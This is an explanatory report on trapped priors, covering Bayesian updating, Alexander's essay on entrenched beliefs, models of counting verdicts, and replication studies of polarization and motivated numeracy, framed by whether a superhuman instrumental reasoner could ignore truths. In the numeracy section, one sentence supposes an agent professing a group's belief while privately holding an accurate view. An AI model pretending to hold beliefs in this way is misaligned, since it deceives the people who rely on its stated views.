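# Trapped priors and whether a superhuman instrumental reasoner can stay unresponsive to some truths

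## Background: beliefs, evidence and instrumental reasoning

A reasoner can be very good at getting what it wants and still hold false beliefs. A question for epistemology and the theory of ideal agents is whether a mind that outperforms every human at prediction and planning could forever fail to accept some particular truth. It might if it had a trapped prior, a belief that contrary evidence fails to weaken because of how the reasoner takes in, interprets or gathers evidence. A natural argument against this possibility is that errors hinder a reasoner's goals, and so capable a mind would notice the effect.

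People who think about superintelligent machines disagree about whether such machines would escape trapped priors. In an online discussion, *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, one participant reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects superintelligences built in the real world to escape them, and then argues the opposite. The dispute is hard to follow without first understanding how learning from evidence works when it goes right.

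### Updating on evidence

The standard account treats belief as a matter of degree. A reasoner's credence in a claim is a number between 0 and 1, and its prior is its credence before some piece of evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two norms accepted by most Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who model rational belief this way. The first is that credences must obey the laws of probability, so the credences in a set of rival possibilities covering every case add up to 1. The second is that when a reasoner learns something, it must reduce its credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to 0, then scale up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. If one surviving possibility seemed twice as likely as another before, it still does, because the evidence fits both and gives no reason to prefer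 either.

For weighing a claim against its rival there is a shorter form of the rule, which uses odds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has seven chances in twelve. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

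The posterior odds are the odds that a claim is true after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The tutorial page *bayes rule odds form* illustrates this with a murder that has two suspects, Professor Plum and Miss Scarlet. The detective initially thinks Scarlet is twice as likely as Plum to be the killer, so the odds on Plum are 1:2. The detective then learns that the killer used a lead pipe. Plum would use a pipe about 60% of the time if he were the killer, and Scarlet about 6% of the time if she were. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, which raises the odds on Plum from 1:2 to 10:2, or 5:1, and the probability of his guilt from 33% to 83%.

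A second detective who started out almost sure of Plum's innocence, at 1 to 100, would go to 1 to 10. A third who already suspected Plum at 10 to 1 would go to 100 to 1. The three still disagree, but the pipe has multiplied everyone's odds by ten. In this sense, a correct update follows the evidence whatever the prior. A very low prior takes more evidence to overcome, but it is not a trap, because each piece of evidence still moves the odds. Someone who gives a claim odds of one to a million needs six independent pieces of tenfold evidence to reach even odds, and a seventh makes the claim ten times likelier than not.

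Bayesian updating cannot change a credence of exactly 0 or 1, because odds of zero, for or against a claim, stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. A reasoner that starts out certain of a falsehood will therefore remain certain of it. But evidence that is more probable if a claim is true than if it is false must raise any credence strictly between 0 and 1.

A bigger problem is that the likelihood ratio also comes from the reasoner, so "following the evidence" has to mean following it as weighed by the reasoner's own likelihoods. Suppose a fourth detective is convinced that Scarlet is cunning and would very probably use a pipe to frame Plum. This detective may think the pipe is just as probable if Scarlet did it as if Plum did, or even more probable, so finding it makes Plum look no guiltier or somewhat more innocent. The detective has still done the multiplication correctly. An agreed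 fact about frequencies often settles such disputes. For example, patients and doctors with different hunches can all use a medical test's known rate of false positives. In other cases, reasoners have fewer agreed facts to rely on. The two norms above do not guarantee that seeing one hundred black ravens and no exceptions will raise a reasoner's confidence that the next raven will be black. Some coherent priors make that confidence fall, and Bayesians disagree about whether any further norm forbids them.

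### No predictable direction

Before anyone examines the body, the first detective can work out how the examination might change the probability of Plum's guilt. By the detective's estimates, there is a 24% chance (a third of 60%, plus two thirds of 6%) that it reveals a lead pipe, which would raise the probability of guilt to 83%. There is a 76% chance that it reveals some other weapon, which would lower the probability to about 17.5%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 33%, the same as the detective's starting probability.

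The same holds for any claim H and any possible evidence E:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

A reasoner's current credence equals the average of the credences it might end up with, each weighted by its probability. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, infers that a reasoner who expects an inquiry will probably shift its credence slightly one way must also allow a small chance of a large shift the other way. It also can never design an inquiry that it expects, on balance, to confirm its theory. He illustrates a violation of this rule with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. An evil life was treated as proof of guilt, and so was a good one, because witches were thought to feign virtue. Both fear and calm in prison were also treated as proof. But if either answer to a question would raise a judge's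 confidence, the judge should have been more confident before asking it, so a good life can be evidence of witchcraft only if an evil life is evidence against it.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, explain the intuition behind the formula, which is that an agent that expected its best guess to rise would have raised it already. They also point out that an agent can sometimes predict the size of its next update, though not its direction. For example, an agent that has seen most of the available evidence can safely expect its next update to be small.

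A Bayesian can also expect to become more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, consider someone watching two fair coin tosses and wondering whether both will come up heads. The credence starts at 25%. After the first toss it moves to 50% or 0% with equal probability, and after the second it is either 100% or 0%. The observer knows from the start that they will end up certain, but can give only a 25% chance to ending up certain of two heads. The same reasoning limits how often a Bayesian can make a large change of mind. For example, a Bayesian who starts at 5% can reach 100% at most 5% of the time.

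All of this concerns what the reasoner itself can expect, but an onlooker who knows the answer can expect something different. If Plum is the murderer, there is a 60% chance of pipe wounds, and the onlooker can calculate that the detective's credence in Plum's guilt will rise on average from 33% to about 57%. So a reasoner's beliefs may move toward the truth on average without the reasoner being able to foresee it. A reasoner that gives some truth a probability of 1% must think there is at most a 1% chance that honest inquiry will leave it certain of that truth. It can still learn the truth if it inquires, but its low expectation may well affect whether it does.

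A reasoner is updating wrongly if its current opinion predicts the direction of its next update. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update towards what one already leans towards, regardless of the evidence. A long run of updates can reveal entrenchment, but a single update cannot, because the evidence sometimes does support the existing opinion.

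### What "instrumental" covers

The other half of the opening question is about competence. In this report, an instrumental reasoner is an agent judged by how well it predicts, plans and chooses means to its goals, whatever the goals are. This usage follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which takes intelligence to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". The usual philosophical notion is slightly narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends, and it gives an example that shows how little this can require of her beliefs. A person who wants a gin and tonic takes a bottle of petrol, believing it is gin, and mixes it with tonic. Her intention still fits her desire and her beliefs.

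There may be nothing wrong with her reasoning under the narrow notion. Bostrom's definition includes prediction, so it counts her mistake about the petrol as a failure, and an agent that often made such mistakes would not outperform anybody. A superhuman instrumental reasoner therefore has to be right about a great many things, roughly those that affect whether its plans will work, but it can be wrong about the rest. For example, someone could run a shipping line superbly while holding a false belief about the colour of some dinosaur's feathers. Bostrom also allows that a superintelligent agent might not be fully instrumentally rational in every domain, so it could be incompetent in some of them.

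Having good goals is also separate from reasoning well about means. The encyclopedia entry describes a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Philosophers who think reasons depend on what is really valuable will say he ought not to press it, but they can still grant that his intention to press it coheres with everything else he believes and wants. Way notes in *Instrumental Rationality* that people seem to be under pressure to take the means to their ends even when they condemn those ends. For example, a man who decides, against his better judgement, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife is irrational in a further way if he then does nothing about it.

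Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still plan flawlessly, and how well an agent plans is what matters for predicting its behavior. Some philosophers call an agent rational only if it also responds to the right reasons. A superhuman instrumental reasoner might not be fully rational in this sense, but it would be just as effective.

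### Ways of missing a truth

Such a reasoner could be unresponsive to a truth in three ways. It might never believe the truth, like Spee's judges, who would have stayed sure of an innocent woman's guilt whatever she did. It might never test the truth, like a man who is so convinced a footbridge will collapse that he takes the road every day and never finds out the bridge would have held. Or it might believe the truth without changing what it does, like a smoker who accepts that cigarettes are shortening his life but smokes as often as before.

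These cases need different remedies. More evidence won't help the judges, because they weigh it wrongly. The man at the footbridge may weigh evidence correctly but have none. He may even be acting sensibly, if the detour is short and the drop is long. The smoker already knows all he needs to know. An agent could share his failing by design, though in him it looks like human weakness. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its original prior, even after learning more, so it can know a fact and still act as it would have before learning it.

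The kind of truth also matters. The odds rule works as described for truths about the observable world, such as whether the bottle holds gin or petrol. Petrol makes some observations far more probable than gin does, so one sniff should be enough to tell which it is.

Bayesian updating does not describe well how people learn mathematical truths, such as the fact that 1,001 is divisible by 7. These truths hold in every possibility, so a reasoner whose credences obey the laws of probability already gives each of them a credence of 1 and has no mathematics left to learn. Actual reasoners learn mathematics by calculating, and the entry on Bayesian epistemology in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem this creates. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, and he rightly became more confident in general relativity. The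 astronomical data were at least fifty years old and he had made no new observation, so on the usual reading of the updating rule his credence should not have changed. Any mind with limited time to calculate can be ignorant of mathematical truths and of what its theories entail, however well it handles evidence.

One candidate for a moral truth, if there are any, is that it is wrong to torture an animal for fun. It is unclear what observations would be more likely if this were true than if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is hard to estimate, and no agreed calculation settles the question either. Bostrom leaves open the possibility that fully grasping moral facts requires some faculty that instrumental skill does not include.

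The value convergence claim is that sufficiently intelligent reasoners will come to share the same values because they are intelligent. One argument for it is that they would discover the moral truths and be moved by them. If a superhuman instrumental reasoner could fail to believe, test or act on a moral truth, intelligence alone would not guarantee that outcome. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, could then be true even if moral truths exist.

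## What a trapped prior is and how one forms

The term "trapped prior" comes from an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, *Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality* (2021). The essay is about belief in general, including political and religious belief, but Alexander took its central idea from a theory of anxiety and depression.

### From perceiving threats to holding beliefs

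In *Better safe than sorry*, Van den Bergh, Brosschot and colleagues (2020) try to explain why the same people tend to suffer from worry, vague memories of their own lives, fears that do not fade and bodily symptoms with no physical cause. They work within predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its own input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. Conscious perception is then a compromise between the prediction and the input, each weighted by its precision, the inverse of its variance. For example, a man waiting for an unusually tall friend will easily mistake a tall stranger for him in the dark, when the input is imprecise, but much less easily in bright sunshine.

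On this account, people who are very sensitive to threat process input in little detail. Because the input is imprecise, the expectation of danger dominates what they perceive, and the errors that should correct that expectation are too vague to do so. Van den Bergh and colleagues call the result a "stagnated error-reduction process". They don't regard it as a simple malfunction, because missing a real threat usually does far more harm than a false alarm. An animal that has often been in danger may therefore benefit from settling quickly on "threat" without the detail.

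The theory is still tentative, and Van den Bergh and colleagues say it is unclear how the brain carries out this strategy. *Errors or Adaptations?*, a critical review of predictive processing in psychiatry, describes a similar proposal about post-traumatic stress, in which trauma leaves very precise expectations of threat that bias the interpretation of ambiguous cues. Another review, *Predictive coding in psychopathology*, calls the field "conceptually rich but still methodologically unsettled" and lists findings that do not fit the predictions neatly.

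Alexander had written about strong priors before this theory appeared. In *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), he imagined a friend who reports a polar bear loose in Berkeley. Alexander wrote that he should conclude the friend is probably wrong, but should also become slightly less sure that Berkeley has no polar bears. He thought that an anti-vaxxer who rejects good evidence is attempting the same kind of reasoning but doing it badly, with too strong a prior and too little weight on new evidence.

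In the 2021 essay, Alexander goes further and argues that good evidence can push a belief the wrong way. He starts with perception. White wine dyed red tastes like red wine to many people, who do not notice that they are combining a taste with an expectation. He thinks the mind then learns from this mixture as though it were raw experience.

The essay's main example is a phobia of dogs. Suppose a woman with this phobia spends the day in a locked room with a Rottweiler, which wags its tail and falls asleep. She expects danger so strongly that the day terrifies her anyway. She may mistake a playful bound for a lunge and a whine for a growl. She leaves more afraid than when she went in, because she has had another terrifying encounter with a dog. Alexander says that a million good experiences would only deepen the fear. In his view, therapists do better by starting with pictures of dogs and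 moving on to a puppy in a cage, since the patient can stay calm enough to register that nothing bad happened.

Alexander says that strong emotion makes such traps more likely but isn't necessary for them. Someone with good reason to think there are no polar bears nearby should eventually change their mind after seeing tracks, clumps of fur and photographs. If their way of combining the prior with new experience were "just a little off", they might reject all this evidence as fake.

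He grants that a prior is probably trapped only relative to the amount of evidence an ordinary person is likely to meet, so overwhelming evidence might still correct it. But he wonders about members of doomsday cults who believe more fervently after the predicted date has passed.

### Why a strong prior is not enough

Some readers of the essay objected that correct updating does not work like this. Under the odds rule, a strong prior slows an update but cannot reverse it. If the prior on polar bears is low, each sighting is unconvincing but still makes polar bears more probable.

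Alexander had noticed the difficulty a month earlier, in *The precision of sensory evidence* (2021). He imagined a depressed person who expects events to rate −9 on a scale from −10 to 10, when they actually average 0. If perception is two parts expectation to one part evidence, an average date will feel like −6. That is bad, but better than expected, so the expectation should rise a little, and enough average dates should bring it close to 0. Some of the people he asked suggested that "bad" might be an all-or-nothing category, so the mind doesn't register that the date was less bad than expected. In the later essay he still could not explain why the correction fails to happen, and he called this a weakness of the model.

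The objection needs one qualification, because the likelihood ratio depends on the reasoner's own beliefs. Someone who sincerely believed that dogs wag their tails mostly when they are about to bite would be correct to treat a wagging tail as evidence of danger. But they would also have to treat a still tail as evidence of safety, or they would be repeating the mistake of Spee's witch judges. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), Dorst points out more generally that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, people who can predict which way their opinions will drift must be irrational, whatever their background beliefs and whomever they trust. He thinks such drift can be rational, so he rejects those assumptions.

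If this is right, a strong prior traps a belief only when the updating is also faulty. Whether a superhuman instrumental reasoner could have trapped priors then depends on which updating faults a very capable mind could have. If strength alone were enough, every reasoner would be vulnerable, because every reasoner is bound to have some strong priors.

### Counting the verdict

One of the faults that readers proposed can be worked out exactly. The phrase "dogs are dangerous" combines two beliefs, one about the dog in front of the woman and one about the share of all dogs that are dangerous. She needs the first belief to decide how to act, and a label is enough for that, because she will run from a dog that is 91% likely to be dangerous as fast as from one that is 99% likely to be. If she then remembers only the label, she will add one more dangerous dog to her record. The fact that the dog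 never bit her won't lead her to correct the record later, since she will remember the meeting as a narrow escape.

Suppose her belief about the share of dangerous dogs is Beta(99,1). This distribution assigns probability across all possible shares and works like a tally of 99 dangerous dogs and one harmless one. Its mean is 99/100, or 0.990. She meets a dog whose behaviour is ten times as probable for a harmless dog as for a dangerous one. The odds that this dog is dangerous fall from 99:1 to 99:10, or a probability of 99/109, about 0.908.

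Correct updating adds 0.908 of a dangerous dog to the tally and 0.092 of a harmless one. The mean falls slightly:

(99 + 0.908) / (100 + 1) = 99.908 / 101 = 0.9892

If she records the dog simply as dangerous, the mean rises slightly:

(99 + 1) / (100 + 1) = 100 / 101 = 0.9901

So a friendly dog has made her more afraid of dogs in general, even though she judged that dog correctly. The two results differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the gap widens if she keeps meeting dogs that are just as friendly.

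| Friendly dogs met | Expected share of dangerous dogs, correct updating | Expected share, each dog recorded as "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9900 | 0.9900 |
| 1 | 0.9892 | 0.9901 |
| 10 | 0.9730 | 0.9909 |
| 50 | 0.7333 | 0.9933 |
| 120 | 0.5000 | 0.9955 |
| 1,000 | 0.1000 | 0.9991 |

With correct updating, she expects only half of dogs to be dangerous after meeting 120 friendly ones. She gets there this quickly partly because, as her opinion of dogs improves, she can look back at the earlier ones and conclude that they were probably harmless too. If she stored the fraction for each dog and never revisited it, she would still escape, but it would take roughly 230 dogs. If she records verdicts, she never escapes, because she labels every one of these dogs "dangerous".

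Stronger evidence could still free her. At the start, she would record a dog as harmless if its behaviour favoured that conclusion by more than 99 to 1. After a thousand wrongly recorded dogs, the behaviour would have to favour it by more than 1,099 to 1. A person who starts with a milder fear, Beta(9,1), gives the first friendly dog only a 47% chance of being dangerous. She records it as harmless, and her mean drops from 0.90 to 0.82, when the correct update would lower it only to 0.86. The same bad habit that traps the first person therefore speeds the second person's recovery. This makes Alexander's concession precise, since whether the belief is trapped depends on how strong it is compared with the evidence that turns up.

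*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models this habit formally. Its agents receive signals about whether the world is in state A or state B. In the paper's example, half of the signals are ambiguous, and a clear signal is right two times in three. Ambiguous signals are equally common in both states, so a Bayesian who remembered them as ambiguous would ignore them. The agents instead interpret each one as evidence for the state they currently think likelier, and they store only that interpretation. Two agents see the same sequence of signals. The true state is A, and the first agent starts by giving it a probability of 3/4, the second 1/4. By the eighth date, the first agent's probability has risen to 96/97 and the second's has fallen to 1/7. If the second agent had ignored the ambiguous signals, its probability would have risen to 4/7.

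Fryer and colleagues prove that two such agents can become almost certain of opposite conclusions and remain so. They also show that if an agent has to act on each situation at once and can't store everything, interpreting ambiguous signals by its current belief is close to the best it can do in the short run. The damage comes when the agent then learns from its interpretation. A patient agent can avoid most of this damage by interpreting some ambiguous signals at random for a long initial period.

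There is some direct evidence that people count verdicts. Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018), in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, told 255 participants about two countries testing missiles, one with one success in six attempts and the other with four in six. Then a missile of unknown origin detonated on the border. A correct reasoner would raise its estimate of both countries' skill, but 35% of the control group raised only the estimate for the better country, as if it had certainly launched the missile. Participants who were first asked for the probability that the better country had launched it answered 78% on average, close to the correct 80%, so the error did not come from misjudging the source. Stating the probability first did not significantly reduce the error.

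Another 12.5% of the control group raised both estimates but raised the better country's by more. Dewitt and colleagues treat this as a sign of a second error, but it is defensible, because a reasoner who began with no opinion about either country and updated exactly on these figures would raise the better country's estimate by 3.0 percentage points and the weaker one's by 2.4. Raising only one estimate is harder to defend. The problem was unfamiliar and had no stakes, so the result shows that people make this mistake but not that it sustains their phobias or political opinions. One reader of Alexander's essay also doubted that people think in such crude labels, since they seem able to feel more or less afraid of a dog.

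### Other ways updating can fail

A closely related fault is to use the same evidence twice. The woman's prior sums up her past experience of dogs, and it has already gone into her perception that the friendly dog is 91% likely to be dangerous. If she treats that perception as a new observation favouring danger by 99 to 10, and multiplies it into her original odds of 99 to 1, she gets about 980 to 1. She has counted her past experience twice and the dog's behaviour only once. This mistake wrongly raises her odds of danger whenever the perception still favours danger. Counting verdicts traps her under the same condition.

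The same loop could affect how people perceive their own bodies. *Physical Activity Decreases Somatic Symptom Distress in the Affect and Symptom Paradigm* describes models in which each episode of feeling ill shapes expectations for the next, so that expectations can increasingly differ from actual bodily signals. Today's posterior should be tomorrow's prior, but it would be a mistake to also count that posterior as new evidence from the body. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) finds a similar loop in learning from testimony. In one of its examples, a listener who believes a senator is honest interprets an exchange accordingly, and the interpretation then seems to confirm that belief. A reasoner can avoid the loop by using its assumptions to reach verdicts but not counting those verdicts as evidence for the assumptions.

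A reasoner may also never consider the true hypothesis. No finite mind can consider every possibility, so it may work from a shortlist and extend it only when every hypothesis on the list predicts badly. Suppose the list includes "there are no polar bears here, but people often think they see them" and leaves out "there are polar bears here". The first hypothesis predicts the reports well enough, so the reasoner never looks for another. Even if it updates flawlessly among the hypotheses on its list, it won't come to think bears are more likely, because it never assigned a probability to their being there. One participant in the discussion agreed that an algorithm could work like this but doubted that people do. Long, quiet camping trips had made the participant's own views feel less stuck, and it is hard to see how a missing hypothesis would explain that.

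Rounding can have a similar effect. Any physical reasoner stores its credences with limited precision, and a human mind may hardly distinguish 90% from certainty. Once a credence rounds up to 1, no evidence can move it. Rounding can also trap a belief that is short of certainty. If the woman kept her estimate only to the nearest percent, the correct fall from 0.9900 to 0.9892 would round back to 0.99. She could meet friendly dogs forever without becoming less afraid, whereas the small changes would add up if she kept a more precise estimate.

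Narrowing the intake of unwelcome experience, the mechanism that Van den Bergh and colleagues proposed, slows a person's loss of fear but doesn't stop it if she still updates correctly. When a frightened person barely takes in a dog's behaviour, her likelihood ratio is close to 1. If fear reduced the ratio from 10 to 1.1, the woman would need to meet about 2,100 friendly dogs, instead of 120, before she expected only half of dogs to be dangerous. Few people with a phobia will ever meet that many, so in practice she might stay afraid for life. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) similarly finds that an agent underreacts to its signals when it suspects that some of them are uninformative.

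Narrowing is more dangerous in a person who also counts verdicts. When the ratio is 10, she will record a friendly dog as dangerous only if she expects more than 91% of dogs to be dangerous, but when the ratio is 1.1, that threshold falls to 52%. A moderate fear that would otherwise have faded can then grow with every friendly dog she meets. This may be why emotion matters so much in Alexander's account even though a trap does not require it.

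### Trapped priors and similar conditions

A trapped prior can look just like a strong one if you measure the belief only once. Two people may both be 99% sure that dogs are dangerous, and only their responses to more friendly dogs will show which of them is stuck. Even that can take many encounters. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) points out that a very lopsided prior takes a long time to change when the evidence is inconclusive, because someone who is nearly certain must become less certain before becoming sure of the opposite. In the dog example, ten friendly dogs lower a correct reasoner's estimate by less than two percentage points, which an onlooker could easily mistake for a refusal to learn.

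Confirmation bias is a reasoner's general tendency to favour what it already believes. It can produce a trapped prior, but it often doesn't. In *First Impressions Matter*, the economists Rabin and Schrag (1999) modelled an agent that sometimes misreads a signal against its current belief as a signal for it, and showed that the agent may become almost certain of a falsehood even after receiving infinite information. Whether this can happen depends on how often it misreads. Suppose 60% of signals point to the truth and the agent currently believes the falsehood. The other 40% already support its belief, so if it misreads more than a sixth of the contrary signals, most of what it perceives will favour the falsehood. An agent that misreads one contrary signal in ten is biased but will eventually find the truth, while one that misreads a quarter of them may never find it. This gives some support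 to Alexander's suggestion that an algorithm need only be slightly off.

Psychologists and economists also use "confirmation bias" for different things. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* distinguishes confirmatory updating from confirmatory reading, in which an agent takes a mixed pair of signals as support for one side. It shows that either can occur without the other. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* argues that the best-known experimental finding is consistent with Bayesian updating. If so, some apparent bias in people may not be a fault.

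Self-serving beliefs come instead from what the believer would like to be true. Alexander's example is that rich people are more likely to think that low taxes on the rich help the economy. He suspects they believe it honestly, and says his account does not explain why. Such a belief needs no strong prior, because a person can lean towards the convenient answer on a question they have never thought about. In an experiment on political news, *The Fake News Effect* (2020) found that people moved their guesses further towards messages that favoured their own party, because they trusted the source of those messages more.

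A philosophical argument also seems to recommend ignoring evidence. Saul Kripke devised this argument, now known as the dogmatism paradox, and Gilbert Harman published it in *Thought* (1973). Suppose a woman knows that her colleague is in Paris. Since what she knows must be true, any evidence that he is elsewhere must be misleading. She can work this out, and nobody wants to be misled, so it seems that she may decide to ignore all such evidence in future. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows anything could dismiss every later argument against it.

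Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If the woman receives a message that her colleague seems to have sent from Rome, she may no longer know that he is in Paris, even if he is. She then has no basis for calling the message misleading. The odds rule gives the same result for any credence below 1. If she is 99% sure that he is in Paris, the message should make her less sure of that, and so less sure that the message is misleading. But if she treats knowledge as a credence of exactly 1, the message can't change her credence under the rule, and she will conclude that it is misleading, as the dogmatist does.

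A dogmatist of this kind has a reason for ignoring evidence, so a better argument might change her mind, but a person with a trapped prior may have no such reason and may be trying to learn. Alexander describes patients who say they know that dogs will not hurt them but still panic when they go into a room with one.

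## Whether ability protects people from entrenched beliefs

Alexander thinks trapped priors affect political partisans as well as frightened patients. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, he cites an experiment in which both sides of the capital punishment debate read the same evidence and became more confident in their own views. He adds that scientifically literate people are more likely to follow their party on disputed scientific questions, as if each new fact made them "wronger". If so, a mind far more capable than any human's might be even less responsive to evidence than people are. Psychologists have since repeated much of this work, and most of the results give less cause for concern.

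### Do people move away from the evidence?

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the capital punishment experiment at Stanford and published it in 1979. They surveyed 151 undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't, along with criticisms and replies. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and the study that didn't at −1.6. Opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. At the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points towards capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points away.

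The lopsided ratings aren't necessarily a fault, since doubting a surprising study can be as reasonable as doubting a report of a polar bear in Berkeley. The students' reported change in views does look like a trap, but it is weak evidence of one. The students estimated how much their own views had changed, although the experimenters could have compared those views before and after. Every student also read both studies, so there was no comparison group.

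Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, addressed both problems. They recruited 683 people online with firm views on capital punishment and randomly assigned each person a pair of reports. Each report favoured deterrence, counted against it or was inconclusive. The 118 people who got the original mixed pair responded much like the Stanford students. Supporters said they had moved 2.6 points in favour, and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points against.

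But the polarization disappeared when Guess and Coppock compared people who had read different reports. People who read two reports supporting deterrence rated their belief in it about one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read two reports against it. The difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. This smaller change need not be irrational, since someone who thinks executions are wrong even if they deter murder has little reason to change their mind.

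Earlier replications are consistent with this. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization when people reported their own change of attitude, but Guess and Coppock know of no replication that found it by comparing attitudes before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence occasionally pushes someone from a moderate position to an extreme one. They suggest that other apparent cases of polarization are people with no prior opinion forming one.

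Guess and Coppock also ran experiments on gun control, with 2,122 people, and the minimum wage, with 1,170. Across all three topics, 23 of the 24 estimated effects on supporters, opponents and moderates were in the direction of the evidence. The gun control effects were mostly tiny, perhaps because the experiment ran just after the 2016 Orlando mass shooting, when people had already heard a great deal about the subject. These results show that backlash is uncommon, but they can't rule it out, because an average can hide a few people who moved against the evidence.

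Other research has examined corrections of false claims. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did, a result that became famous as the "backfire effect." Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tried the same design on many other issues and, by Guess and Coppock's account, found backfire in only one of 36 versions. Their full series grew to 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and they concluded that they had found no correction capable of triggering the effect. A better-supported exception concerns vaccines. Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting a myth about vaccination made people who were already wary of it less willing to vaccinate, and a second experiment found the same. But willingness to vaccinate can fall even when the correction has changed people's beliefs.

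### Numeracy and partisanship

The best-known evidence that ability makes beliefs more entrenched comes from a study in which Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results to interpret. Some saw results for a skin cream, and others saw results on whether banning concealed handguns had raised or lowered crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the figures favour gun control.

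People who scored higher on a numeracy test did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, they did better only when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were the most divided. In the study's statistical model, partisans were more likely to get the handgun problem right when the answer suited them than when it didn't, by 25 percentage points for those with low numeracy and 45 points for those with high numeracy.

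Kahan and colleagues explain this by proposing that people check an answer only when they dislike it. The quick reading of the table is wrong, but partisans who like it stop there, however numerate they are. Those who dislike it look again, and then they need numeracy to find the mistake. If this is right, ability could entrench a belief even when all of a person's calculations are correct, because they only do the ones that might help their side.

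Kahan has also argued that such reasoning can serve people's interests. Guess and Coppock summarize his view as saying that rejecting a scientific consensus can be "expressively rational" if it strengthens a person's place in a group. One voter's opinion on gun control will hardly affect crime, but it may well affect their friendships. This matters for instrumental reasoners because it describes a false belief that helps its holder. But an agent that was good enough at pretending could profess the group's belief and keep an accurate view for its own use.

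The experiment has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found partisan bias but did not find that it increased with numeracy. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), which defended the original work, disputed whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication. Kahan and a co-author blamed failed replications on small samples that did not represent ordinary Americans.

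Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) set out to meet that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans, drawn from a survey panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough. They kept the original numbers in the table and covered gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the correct answer suited their politics or not.

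On gun control, the original topic, the pattern leaned the other way. A congenial answer raised accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by only 2 among the more numerate half. That difference could be chance, and so could a hint of the original pattern on taxation. Across all five topics, ability made people more accurate but left their partisan bias about the same. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports something similar. More numerate people made smaller errors overall, but their attitudes to climate change skewed their errors in a particular direction just as much.

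Other results are mixed. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, gave about 1,200 Swedes similar tables. More numerate people were less biased about whether refugees increase crime but more biased about whether gender quotas hurt company profits. Limiting people to 45 seconds didn't change the bias, which fits poorly with both the view that partisans reason their way into error and the view that taking their time would help them avoid it. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no partisan bias among 1,114 people reading tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

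Some of the bias seems to come from people who guess based on their politics because they can't or don't want to do the calculation. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave British participants a table about whether Muslim prayer rooms affect support for Islamic extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but putting the percentages in the table reduced it substantially.

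This also weakens Alexander's point about science literacy. If educated partisans are further apart than uneducated ones, at most one side can be getting further from the truth, and the other may be learning. Educated partisans may also know their party's views better. Strömbäck and colleagues cite a more direct test, an experiment by Ben Tappin and others on how people change their minds. People who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking updated more like an unbiased Bayesian.

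### When people don't know they should be impartial

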